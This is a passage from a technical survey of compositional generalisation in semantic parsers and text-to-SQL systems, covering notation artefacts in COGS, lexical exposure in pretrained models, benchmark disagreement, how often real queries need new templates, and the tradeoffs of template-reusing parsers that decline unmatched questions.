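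In another experiment, they first trained a Transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then fine-tuned it on the original SCAN training set. The model did very badly on "jump" when they updated all the weights, but almost perfectly when they froze the encoder and decoder and trained only the word vectors and the output layer. Full fine-tuning on a narrow dataset had made the network stop using a rule it had already learned. The networks were tiny and the language artificial, but this is cleaner evidence of such a loss than BART's results on the FROM clause, because the researchers also controlled the earlier training.

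### Symbols that carry no meaning

In COGS formulas, the variable `x_3` consists of three tokens: `x`, `_` and `3`. Only the number distinguishes one variable from another. *ReCOGS* reports what happened when the first two tokens were left out of every formula:

| Use of a person's name that is new in the test | Transformer, original | Transformer, shorter variables | LSTM, original | LSTM, shorter variables |
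|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an object, after training only as a subject | 74.4 | 91.9 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| As an object, after training only by itself | 62.4 | 81.1 | 21.9 | 18.1 |

The proposed explanation is an output prior, meaning that the decoder favors tokens that were common in its training outputs. In the training formulas, a comma precedes `x` 44,846 times but precedes "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times. After writing a comma, the decoder therefore assigns a high probability to a variable. Without the `x`, that probability is spread over many different numbers. The Transformer's overall COGS score rose only from 81.3% to 83.6%, so the change was barely visible in the average.

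A second problem is that the numbers give each word's position in the sentence, so a long sentence needs numbers that never occur in training. A network can fail on deeply nested clauses because it has never learned to use a number such as `48`. Another *ReCOGS* experiment joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the variables. The new examples were longer but no more deeply nested, yet both networks became much better at deeper nesting.

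Moving objects to the front of some training sentences, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lent", raised the Transformer's accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects from 0% to 18.6%. Phrases like "painting the spaceship", described earlier, raised it to 82.7% when their formulas shared the label of prepositional phrases, and to about 25% when they did not. The gain from the shared label reflects more than notation, because the training set then contains something very close to the missing formula, already in subject position.

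The original numbering also makes COGS easier in one respect, because a network can infer a variable's number from the word's position. When the researchers used random numbers instead, scores fell. They therefore suggest a scoring method that accepts any consistent renaming. For example, `table(46) AND sturdy(46)` would match `table(1) AND sturdy(1)`, since both describe one sturdy table, but not `table(46) AND sturdy(7)`, which describes two things.

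A simpler notation can also leave out part of the task. Qiu and colleagues used a version of COGS without variables, in which "A zebra needs to walk" becomes:

`need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`

This formula is also true if one zebra needs a different zebra to walk. *ReCOGS* therefore treats high scores in this notation as partly illusory, and that criticism applies to the 99.2% that Drozdov and colleagues obtained with Codex. Smaller models, however, still do poorly on new structures when the variables are dropped. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites earlier results in which dropping them raised accuracy on the structural cases only from about 0% to 10%.

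### Words the model has met before

COGS assumes that the model has never seen "hedgehog" as an object. That holds for a network trained from scratch, but T5's pretraining text almost certainly includes sentences in which somebody sees or likes a hedgehog. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, replaced the held-out words in two ways:

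- They used invented spellings such as "bahufowu", after checking that these did not occur in the pretraining text. T5 reads such a word as a series of familiar pieces.
- They added entirely new symbols to T5's vocabulary, each with a new vector that pretraining had never adjusted.

T5-base's overall COGS score fell from 83% to between 64% and 69% with invented spellings, and to 32% or lower with new symbols. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier work had substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalise.

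They also made a control test that puts the replaced words in new sentences but keeps them in the same grammatical roles as in training. The table compares this test with the lexical cases of COGS.

| Held-out words | Familiar role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| Invented spellings (four types) | 70% to 78% | 74% to 80% |
| New symbols, random starting vectors | 79.3% | 36.8% |
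| New symbols, starting from the average vector | 37.9% | 7.0% |

With invented spellings, T5 did no worse in new roles than in familiar ones, so the drop from 96% seems to come from the strange words and is poor evidence that T5 can't put a word in a new role. With the new symbols, T5's scores did differ greatly between roles. T5 could produce the symbols, since about 97% of its predictions for the lexical cases contained at least one. But the scores depended heavily on the symbols' starting vectors, so they partly measure how well a new vector fits into a pretrained network.

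A smaller T5 without pretraining scored 75% on COGS with new symbols, while the fully pretrained version scored 28%. The decline that Kim and colleagues describe with more pretraining data isn't steady, since the model pretrained on 100 million tokens had the highest score, 79%.

Pretraining must have benefits besides exposing models to the held-out words. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on program code, also did better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch.

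Earlier exposure is also a concern for image models. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy dropped steadily as the tested combinations went from seen to unseen.

### Different steps, same result

A combination can be new on paper and still ask for nothing new. Pruthi and colleagues trained small Transformers to apply a series of functions to a string of six letters. Three of the functions are:

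- **sort**, which puts the letters in alphabetical order
- **filter**, which keeps only the vowels
- **mode**, which returns the most frequent letter

Suppose the training set includes "filter, then mode, then sort", and the test set includes "mode, then sort, then filter". The table shows both sequences worked out for two words.

| Input | Filter, mode, sort | Mode, sort, filter |
|---|---|---|
| banana | aaa → a → a | a → a → a |
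| pepper | ee → e → e | p → p → nothing |

For "banana", both sequences return "a". They give the same result whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel, so on those strings a model can answer the test question correctly by repeating what it learned for the training sequence. For "pepper", where the most frequent letter is a consonant, the results differ and the training sequence's answer is wrong.

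Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences composition equivalent if they give the same result on a given set of inputs. To find equivalents, they ran every pair of sequences on 1,000 random strings and linked the pairs whose results matched often enough. They made splits in which either none or all of the test sequences had an equivalent in training. The models in the next table learned only from final results, not intermediate steps.

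| Matches needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy, no equivalents in training | Accuracy, equivalents for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of strings | 4% | 70% |
| 50% of strings | 28% | 84% |
| 95% of strings | 84% | 91% |

With the strictest separation (first row), accuracy fell almost to zero. Removing only near-exact duplicates (last row) is not enough, because sequences that agree on, say, 60% of strings then count as unrelated. The models still scored 84% on that test, which supposedly had no overlap.

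A 1% match is very weak, so the strictest split also separates sequences that mostly behave differently. A second experiment avoided this problem by using six functions that each replace letters according to a random one-to-one table, so that no two sequences did the same thing. Models trained on final results scored exactly 0% on new sequences of two to six functions. Adding a function that does nothing made many sequences equivalent, and the scores were then nearly perfect. Models trained to write out every intermediate result did well in both versions.

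The other property they studied is module coverage, which is how often each function appears in each position, and next to each other function, in training compared with the test. For a sequence of $k$ functions, let $p_j(f)$ be the share of training sequences with function $f$ in position $j$, and $q_j(f)$ the share of test sequences. The shift in positions is

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{f} q_j(f)\,\ln\frac{q_j(f)}{p_j(f)}.$$

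In sequences of two functions, if one function comes first in 60% of training sequences and 40% of test sequences, and the other comes first in the rest, the shift is 0.08. If the first function's shares are 90% and 10%, the shift is 1.76. As in the earlier finding, accuracy falls as training and test become more skewed, even for models that write out each step. Accuracy fell faster for sort, filter and the other string functions than for the random tables. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this difference to shortcuts based on equivalent sequences.

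These tasks use synthetic sequences, not database queries. In the test closest to ordinary programming, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) to predict the output of short programs. Accuracy improved substantially when training included other programs for the same function, but only slightly on functions absent from training. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change this.

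A parser can get credit on an unseen template by reusing an equivalent one from training if the benchmark measures execution accuracy, but not if it measures exact match. For example, the training queries might find the most populous state by sorting, while the reference query computes a maximum. The reference template counts as unseen, yet the parser can get full credit under execution accuracy by sorting.

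### Do the benchmarks agree?

If benchmarks all measured the same ability, they would mostly put models in the same order. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, ranked six kinds of model, including BART and T5, on 18 splits of SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider. To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's $\tau$. If two splits put a share $s$ of the model pairs in the same order, and there are no ties,

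$$\tau = 2s - 1.$$

The average between different splits was 0.22, which corresponds to agreement on about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Repeated runs on the same split averaged 0.76, or 88% of pairs. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7.

BART's scores vary widely between benchmarks. It scored 79% on COGS, close to T5's 83%, and 77% on new GeoQuery templates. But on SCAN's "jump" test, BART scored 0.4%, while T5 scored 95%.

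Splits of GeoQuery and Spider, the two datasets with questions written by people, agreed better, both within each dataset and between the two, with an average of 0.54. The source of the data mattered slightly more than the kind of split. Different splits of the same dataset averaged 0.38, and the same kind of split on different datasets averaged 0.32. Length splits, which seem to test the same thing in every dataset, averaged only 0.16.

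SCAN agreed least with the rest, perhaps partly because it doesn't test dependencies between parts of the output. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) points out this weakness and notes that very simple networks can therefore do well without composing anything in an interesting way. SQL has many of these dependencies, such as the repeated table name in the Utah query.

Model rankings on GeoQuery's ordinary split and its template split, which tests new combinations, had a $\tau$ of 0.73, among the strongest agreement between splits. Scores can therefore be much lower on a template split without changing which model looks best. But with only six kinds of model, swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking changes $\tau$ by 0.13, so the individual figures are rough.

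Sun and colleagues also replaced words in GeoQuery and SCAN with invented ones. The pretrained models' scores dropped sharply, while the other models' scores did not, and the models' ranking changed again.

### Asking the model for the rule

In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) propose not splitting the data into training and test sets. They show a model every example in a small dataset and ask it to write a program that generates the outputs from the inputs. A model that understands how the parts combine should be able to write a short, correct program.

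In their task, the input is a string of four letters, each with two possible values, and the output is a grid of 16 cells. Each letter determines four of the cells. There are 16 possible strings. The researchers convert the model's program into a table of rules and count the input and output values in it:

- If each rule links one letter to its own four cells, there are eight rules with five values each, or 40 in total.
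- If the program simply lists all 16 examples, each entry has four letters and 16 cells, or 320 values in total.

Each example that the program gets wrong adds another 20. If $L$ is the result, limited to the range from 40 to 320, the score is

$$C = 100 \times \frac{320 - L}{280}.$$

A program that lists every example makes no errors but scores 0, whereas a program with 60 values and two errors has $L = 100$ and scores about 79.

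When each letter controlled a row of the grid, o3-mini scored 96, the highest of the 11 models in the main experiment. It scored 27 when each letter controlled a column and 1 when the cells were random. The rule is equally simple in all three cases, but rows are easier to spot in text that runs from left to right. The score therefore depends on both how visible the pattern is and whether the model can use it.

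The method has other weaknesses, most of which Xu and colleagues acknowledge. It requires a model that can program. The models they tested could translate a rule stated in words into code with at least 98% accuracy, but a harder task might exceed their programming skills. The hand-made rules for converting programs into tables may not suit other tasks, and the evidence comes from one toy task. The scores also had no significant correlation with ordinary accuracy on unseen strings. Qwen-Max got all the unseen strings right in the version with rows, but scored only 47 for its programs.

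For a fine-tuned BART parser, which can't explain its rules in Python, the test isn't available at all. Researchers still have to rely on a split, and the findings above suggest what they should report with the score:

- The score for each random seed, since one change of seed took a COGS model to 2.5%.
- How they chose the checkpoint and settings, and on which examples. A development set drawn from the training distribution could not tell a 62% model from an 80% one.
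- Separate scores for known words in new roles and for new structures. An 81% average on COGS concealed three zeros.
- How many words or structures in training behave like the held-out one, and how evenly they are spread. More verbs nearly solved SCAN's "jump" test.
- Results in a second output notation with the same meaning, because two meaningless tokens cost a Transformer up to 19 points.
- For pretrained models, results with invented words in both familiar and new roles. Without the familiar roles, T5's trouble with odd spellings looks like a failure to recombine.
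- The share of test items with an equivalent in training, at more than one level of strictness, and how far the positions of the parts have shifted. A loose check for equivalents left accuracy at 84% where a strict one left 4%.
- Scores on several datasets, including one with questions from people, since two benchmarks agree on the order of two models only slightly more often than chance.

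## How much does template overfitting matter for querying real databases?

A parser that overfits its training templates does little harm as long as users' questions fit those templates. How often questions depart from them depends mainly on who is asking.

### How often do users need a new template?

Computer programs repeat query templates the most. *Sibyl* (2024) describes four production workloads in which over 94.5% of queries shared a template with at least one other query. A template here is a query with only its values removed. Most of the queries came from applications that repeatedly send the same prepared query with different values. These applications don't need a semantic parser, so the figure is a poor guide to what people ask.

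Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi (2025), in *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions*, studied questions closer to those a parser would receive. Executives at a large bank had sent them in ordinary language to the administrators of its data warehouse. By the same definition of a template, about 30% of the queries had a template that occurred only once, and about 22% had one that occurred twice. The researchers estimate that more than half of the questions would have followed an earlier one with the same template. But at least 41% would have had a new template when they arrived, counting the 30% and the first query of each pair in the 22%.

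Li, Mimno and Jo (2026), in *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, collected 20,489 queries on 376 databases and reduced each one to two kinds of template. A "hard" template replaces names and values with placeholders but keeps track of which are tables, columns or aliases (short names for tables). A "soft" template replaces every name with the same word. The query for Utah's population has this soft template:

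`SELECT variable FROM variable WHERE variable = string`

This is one of the two most common soft templates in the collection, and the incorrect query that looks for Utah among the cities also has it. Judged by its soft template, the Utah question isn't new, so a parser can have learned every soft template and still make that error.

The table shows how many templates it takes to cover a given share of the queries, starting with the most common.

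| Share of queries | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft templates | 7 | 42 | 140 | 605 | 2,565 | 4,587 |
| Hard templates | 9 | 58 | 306 | 1,616 | 4,677 | 6,699 |

The paper's introduction says that the top 13% of templates cover 90% of queries, but its abstract and results give 70% for the same 13% of soft templates. The 90% figure can't be right, because 2,341 soft templates occur only once, and the other 49% together cover only 89% of queries.

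The middle of the table matters most for few-shot fine-tuning, because a set of 500 training examples contains at most 500 templates. Even if these were the 500 most common soft templates, more than 30% of the queries in this collection would need a different one.

Single-use templates also help to estimate how often the next query will be new. If $n_1$ of $N$ queries have a template that occurs only once, the Good–Turing estimate from statistics is

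$$P(\text{new template}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}.$$

| Queries | What the template leaves out | Estimated chance of a new template |
|---|---|---|
| Four production workloads | Values | Under 5.5% |
| Questions from bank executives | Values | About 30% |
| Li and colleagues, soft templates | Values and all names | 11% |
| Li and colleagues, hard templates | Values and names, but not their roles | 20% |

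These estimates assume that the parser was trained on the whole collection and that the next query comes from the same source. A parser trained on only a few hundred examples would encounter new templates more often.

### Can benchmarks stand in for users?

Li and colleagues used no logs of real users' queries. They took 87% of their data from the benchmarks Spider and BIRD. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote another 2,112 pairs of questions and SQL queries, at three levels of difficulty, for 88 database designs. The researchers checked these pairs by hand, but that check didn't measure how often anyone would ask such questions.

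How often templates repeat in a benchmark depends heavily on how its makers built it. Jivani and colleagues found that templates that recur with only the values changed covered 966 of the 1,034 development questions in Spider, but only 134 of the 1,534 in BIRD. A pooled count combines these two different levels of repetition. It may also overstate variety, because two queries that always return the same answer can have different templates.

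The rarer templates in the count tend to be more complex. Soft templates that occur at least 100 times average 0.41 joins (links between two tables), while those that occur once average 1.10. If real workloads are similar, many of the templates unfamiliar to a parser will appear in harder questions.

### Matching the training data to the target

A developer can't avoid every new template but can choose training data that resemble the expected queries. *Do LLMs Align with My Task?* (Rafiei, Heisler and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this resemblance predicts the effect of fine-tuning. The study compared three sets of SQL: the fine-tuning data, the correct queries for the target questions, and the queries the model writes for those questions before fine-tuning.

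They first removed names and values from each query. BIRD's training set contains 32% of the distinct templates in its development set, and the training set of Gretel, a large synthetic dataset, contains 61% of those in its test set. But long templates can be similar without being identical, so the researchers mainly compared shorter sequences of up to 15 tokens, such as a grouping clause followed by a sorting clause. If $P(i)$ and $Q(i)$ are the shares of sequence $i$ in two sets of queries, the difference between the sets is

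$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)},$$

and their alignment is

$$A(P,Q) = e^{-D(P \| Q)/c}.$$

The constant $c$ sets the scale. Identical sets have an alignment of 1. The alignment ratio then compares the training data with what the model already does:

$$AR = \frac{A(\text{target}, \text{training data})}{A(\text{target}, \text{model's output})}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that the training data are closer to the target than the model's own queries are, so fine-tuning should help. For example, the output of CodeLlama 7B has an alignment of 0.49 with BIRD, and BIRD's training data have an alignment of 0.74, so the ratio for fine-tuning on BIRD is 1.51. With Gretel as the target, the alignments are 0.68 and 0.42, and the ratio is 0.62. After fine-tuning on BIRD, the model's alignment rose by 0.14 with BIRD and fell by 0.22 with Gretel, as expected. Its alignment with Spider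 rose by 0.23, even though the ratio was 0.84.

The next table shows how well the ratio predicted the percentage change in execution accuracy.

| Model family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 7 and 13 | 0.624 | 0.030 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5, 1.5 and 7 | 0.540 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3, 7 and 14 | 0.029 | 0.941 |

The first two correlations are moderate. Squaring them shows that the ratio accounts for 39% and 29% of the variation in the accuracy changes. The p-values imply only about 12 and 15 data points. Training and test questions from the same benchmark also share wording style and annotation habits, so structure may not explain all of the link.

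The ratio did not predict how fine-tuning would affect the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder models. Fine-tuning changed their accuracy by less than 1%, probably because their pretraining had already covered these kinds of SQL well. The risk of losing accuracy by training on poorly matched data therefore seems smaller for models that already write good SQL, at least with training sets of thousands of examples.

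Rafiei and colleagues also examined Gretel questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning on BIRD and incorrectly afterwards. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model wrote 129 queries that selected a sum next to another column, as in the total investment for each region, and 63 that selected only a sum. Afterwards, it wrote 13 and 209. In BIRD's training set, a sum appears alone 1,168 times and next to another column 35 times, so the model had moved towards the more common pattern and was giving a single total where the user wanted one per region.

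Not every change followed the training frequencies. The number of queries with `UNION`, which combines two sets of results, rose from 2 to 23, although the training set has only 22. The sample includes only questions where fine-tuning did harm, so we can't tell from it how often the same tendencies helped.

A small sample of target queries is enough for a rough check of alignment, though someone still has to write the correct SQL for that sample. In nine of ten cases, alignment measured on two queries per database from BIRD and 1% of Gretel's test set changed in the same direction after fine-tuning on BIRD as alignment measured on the full data.

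### Reusing templates on purpose

If many questions do repeat, a system can store their templates and reuse them openly. Jivani and colleagues built such a system, TeCoD, for companies that have some questions with expert-written SQL but too few for fine-tuning. It works as follows:

1. It removes the values from each stored query but keeps the tables and columns.
2. A language model writes other wordings of the question, and the system masks the values in these too.
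3. When a new question arrives, the system finds the stored wordings closest to it. A small model, trained for this purpose, decides whether the best template fits.
4. If the template fits, a language model fills in the values. At each step it can choose only tokens that the template allows, so it can't change the structure.
5. If the template doesn't fit, the language model writes the whole query in the usual way, with similar questions and their SQL in the prompt.

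Finegan-Dollak and colleagues' slot-filling parser from 2018 also reused templates, but it had no way to handle a question outside its collection.

The table gives execution accuracy on BIRD questions that had a matching template in the store. OpenAI's o3-mini created the stored examples by changing the values and wording of the test questions.

| Model | No examples | Three similar examples | Told to follow the template | Forced to follow it |
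|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS, 1B | 40.9 | 50.7 | 54.6 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 44.8 | 73.9 | 84.2 | 89.2 |
| XiYanSQL-QwenCoder, 14B | 55.7 | 79.9 | 90.4 | 88.1 |

The smallest model gained most from being forced to follow the template. The largest did slightly better when free to depart from it, perhaps because it could then correct a badly chosen template. The advantage of forcing also nearly vanished when the stored and test questions both came from the benchmark itself. On 73 such questions, the model got 66 right when forced and 65 with three similar examples.

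Most of the remaining errors were wrong values in the right template. In one query, the model correctly used 3539 as the amount but also used it as the account number, which should have been 3.

### What happens when no stored template fits?

TeCoD correctly rejected all templates for 89% of the BIRD questions that had no matching template. For the other 11%, it forced the query into a template that didn't fit, which guarantees the wrong SQL. Accuracy on unmatched questions fell by 3% to 7%. The expected drop is about 5.5%, half of 11%, because the usual method gets roughly half of these questions right.

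The matching step could also repeat the Utah error. A stored question about Chicago becomes "how many people live in [string]", attached to a template for the table of cities. With the name masked, nothing in the wording shows that the template applies only to cities, so the matcher would have to recognize from the name that Utah is not a city.

After a correct rejection, the language model still has to build the query. The CompoST benchmark measures how this gets harder as questions differ more from the training examples. Its full patterns consist of two or three chains of facts that meet at the answer, and each chain has two or three links. The earlier example about Malia Obama's parent is a smaller pattern, with one chain of two links and another of one link.

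For each of three datasets, Schmidt and colleagues took 75 full patterns and generated a question for every connected part of each pattern, which gave 2,803 questions per dataset. For a nine-link pattern, the training set contains parts with up to six, four or two links. They sorted the remaining questions by the size of the full pattern and used the lower half for validation and the upper half for testing. The table compares the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's validation scores with the test scores given earlier.

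| Links in training questions | Training | Validation (smaller patterns) | Test (larger patterns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 75% | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Up to 50% | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Up to 25% | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

On the smaller patterns, the score fell only when the training questions had at most 25% of the links. In that dataset, the model could handle three single links side by side after seeing at most two links at once, but it scored only 0.01 on questions with three chains of three links.

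A correct answer doesn't prove that the model combined the parts, because a model can get a whole question right and one of its parts wrong. Schmidt and colleagues therefore calculated a second F1 score, which credits a correct answer only if the model also answers every smaller question within the full one. It penalises a wrong answer if the model got enough of the parts right to cover the whole question. On the test questions, the fine-tuned model scored 0.31, 0.22 and 0.10.

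These figures probably exaggerate the problem for an ordinary database. The typical rare query in Li and colleagues' collection has about one join, so nine-link questions are far larger. The GPT-4o-mini version also dates from July 2024 and is well behind the best models of late 2026. The drop in scores from familiar to larger questions is more informative than the scores themselves.

### Two parsers with the same average

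Suppose a company is choosing between two parsers, and 80% of its users' questions have familiar templates. Parser A relies heavily on recall and gets 95% of the familiar questions right but only 40% of the new ones. Parser B gets 90% and 60%. These numbers are invented. If $u$ is the share of new templates, and $a_f$ and $a_n$ are the accuracies on familiar and new templates, the average accuracy is

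$$(1-u)\,a_f + u\,a_n.$$

Parser A's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84, and parser B's is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84. Each parser gets 160 of 1,000 questions wrong, but A makes 120 of its errors on the 200 new questions, while B makes 80.

Which parser is better depends on the users. At the application workloads' rate of 5.5% new templates, A would average 92% and B 88%. At the bank's rate of 30%, A would average 78.5% and B 81%. A test set with too many familiar questions would therefore favour the parser that relies more on recall.

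High average accuracy doesn't help users recognise wrong answers. Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, gives the example of a sales manager who can't read SQL and sees only a sentence with a number in it. If the system is right 85% of the time, she can't tell which answers to trust, because a wrong total looks just like a right one.

Wu led a system at Apple from 2021 to 2024 that took the opposite approach. It answered only questions that fitted a fixed set of templates, asked the user to confirm its understanding of the question, and declined everything else. A language model could help interpret the question and word the reply, but fixed rules produced the query. Wu publishes no accuracy figures, so the report supports the reasoning behind the design but doesn't show how well it worked.

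Parser A could also decline questions that a matcher rejects. Suppose the matcher accepts 92% of the familiar questions and wrongly accepts 11% of the new ones, which is close to TeCoD's results on BIRD. Parser A still gets 95% of the accepted familiar questions right, but it gets all of the accepted new ones wrong because the template doesn't fit.

| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
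|---|---|---|---|
| Parser A, answers everything | 840 | 160 | 0 |
| Parser B, answers everything | 840 | 160 | 0 |
| Parser A, declines unmatched questions | 699 | 59 | 242 |

Declining to answer removes 101 wrong answers but also 141 right ones. If declining does no harm in itself, this is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong figure in a financial report easily does that much harm, but wrong results in a product search may not, because the shopper can see that they are wrong and try again.
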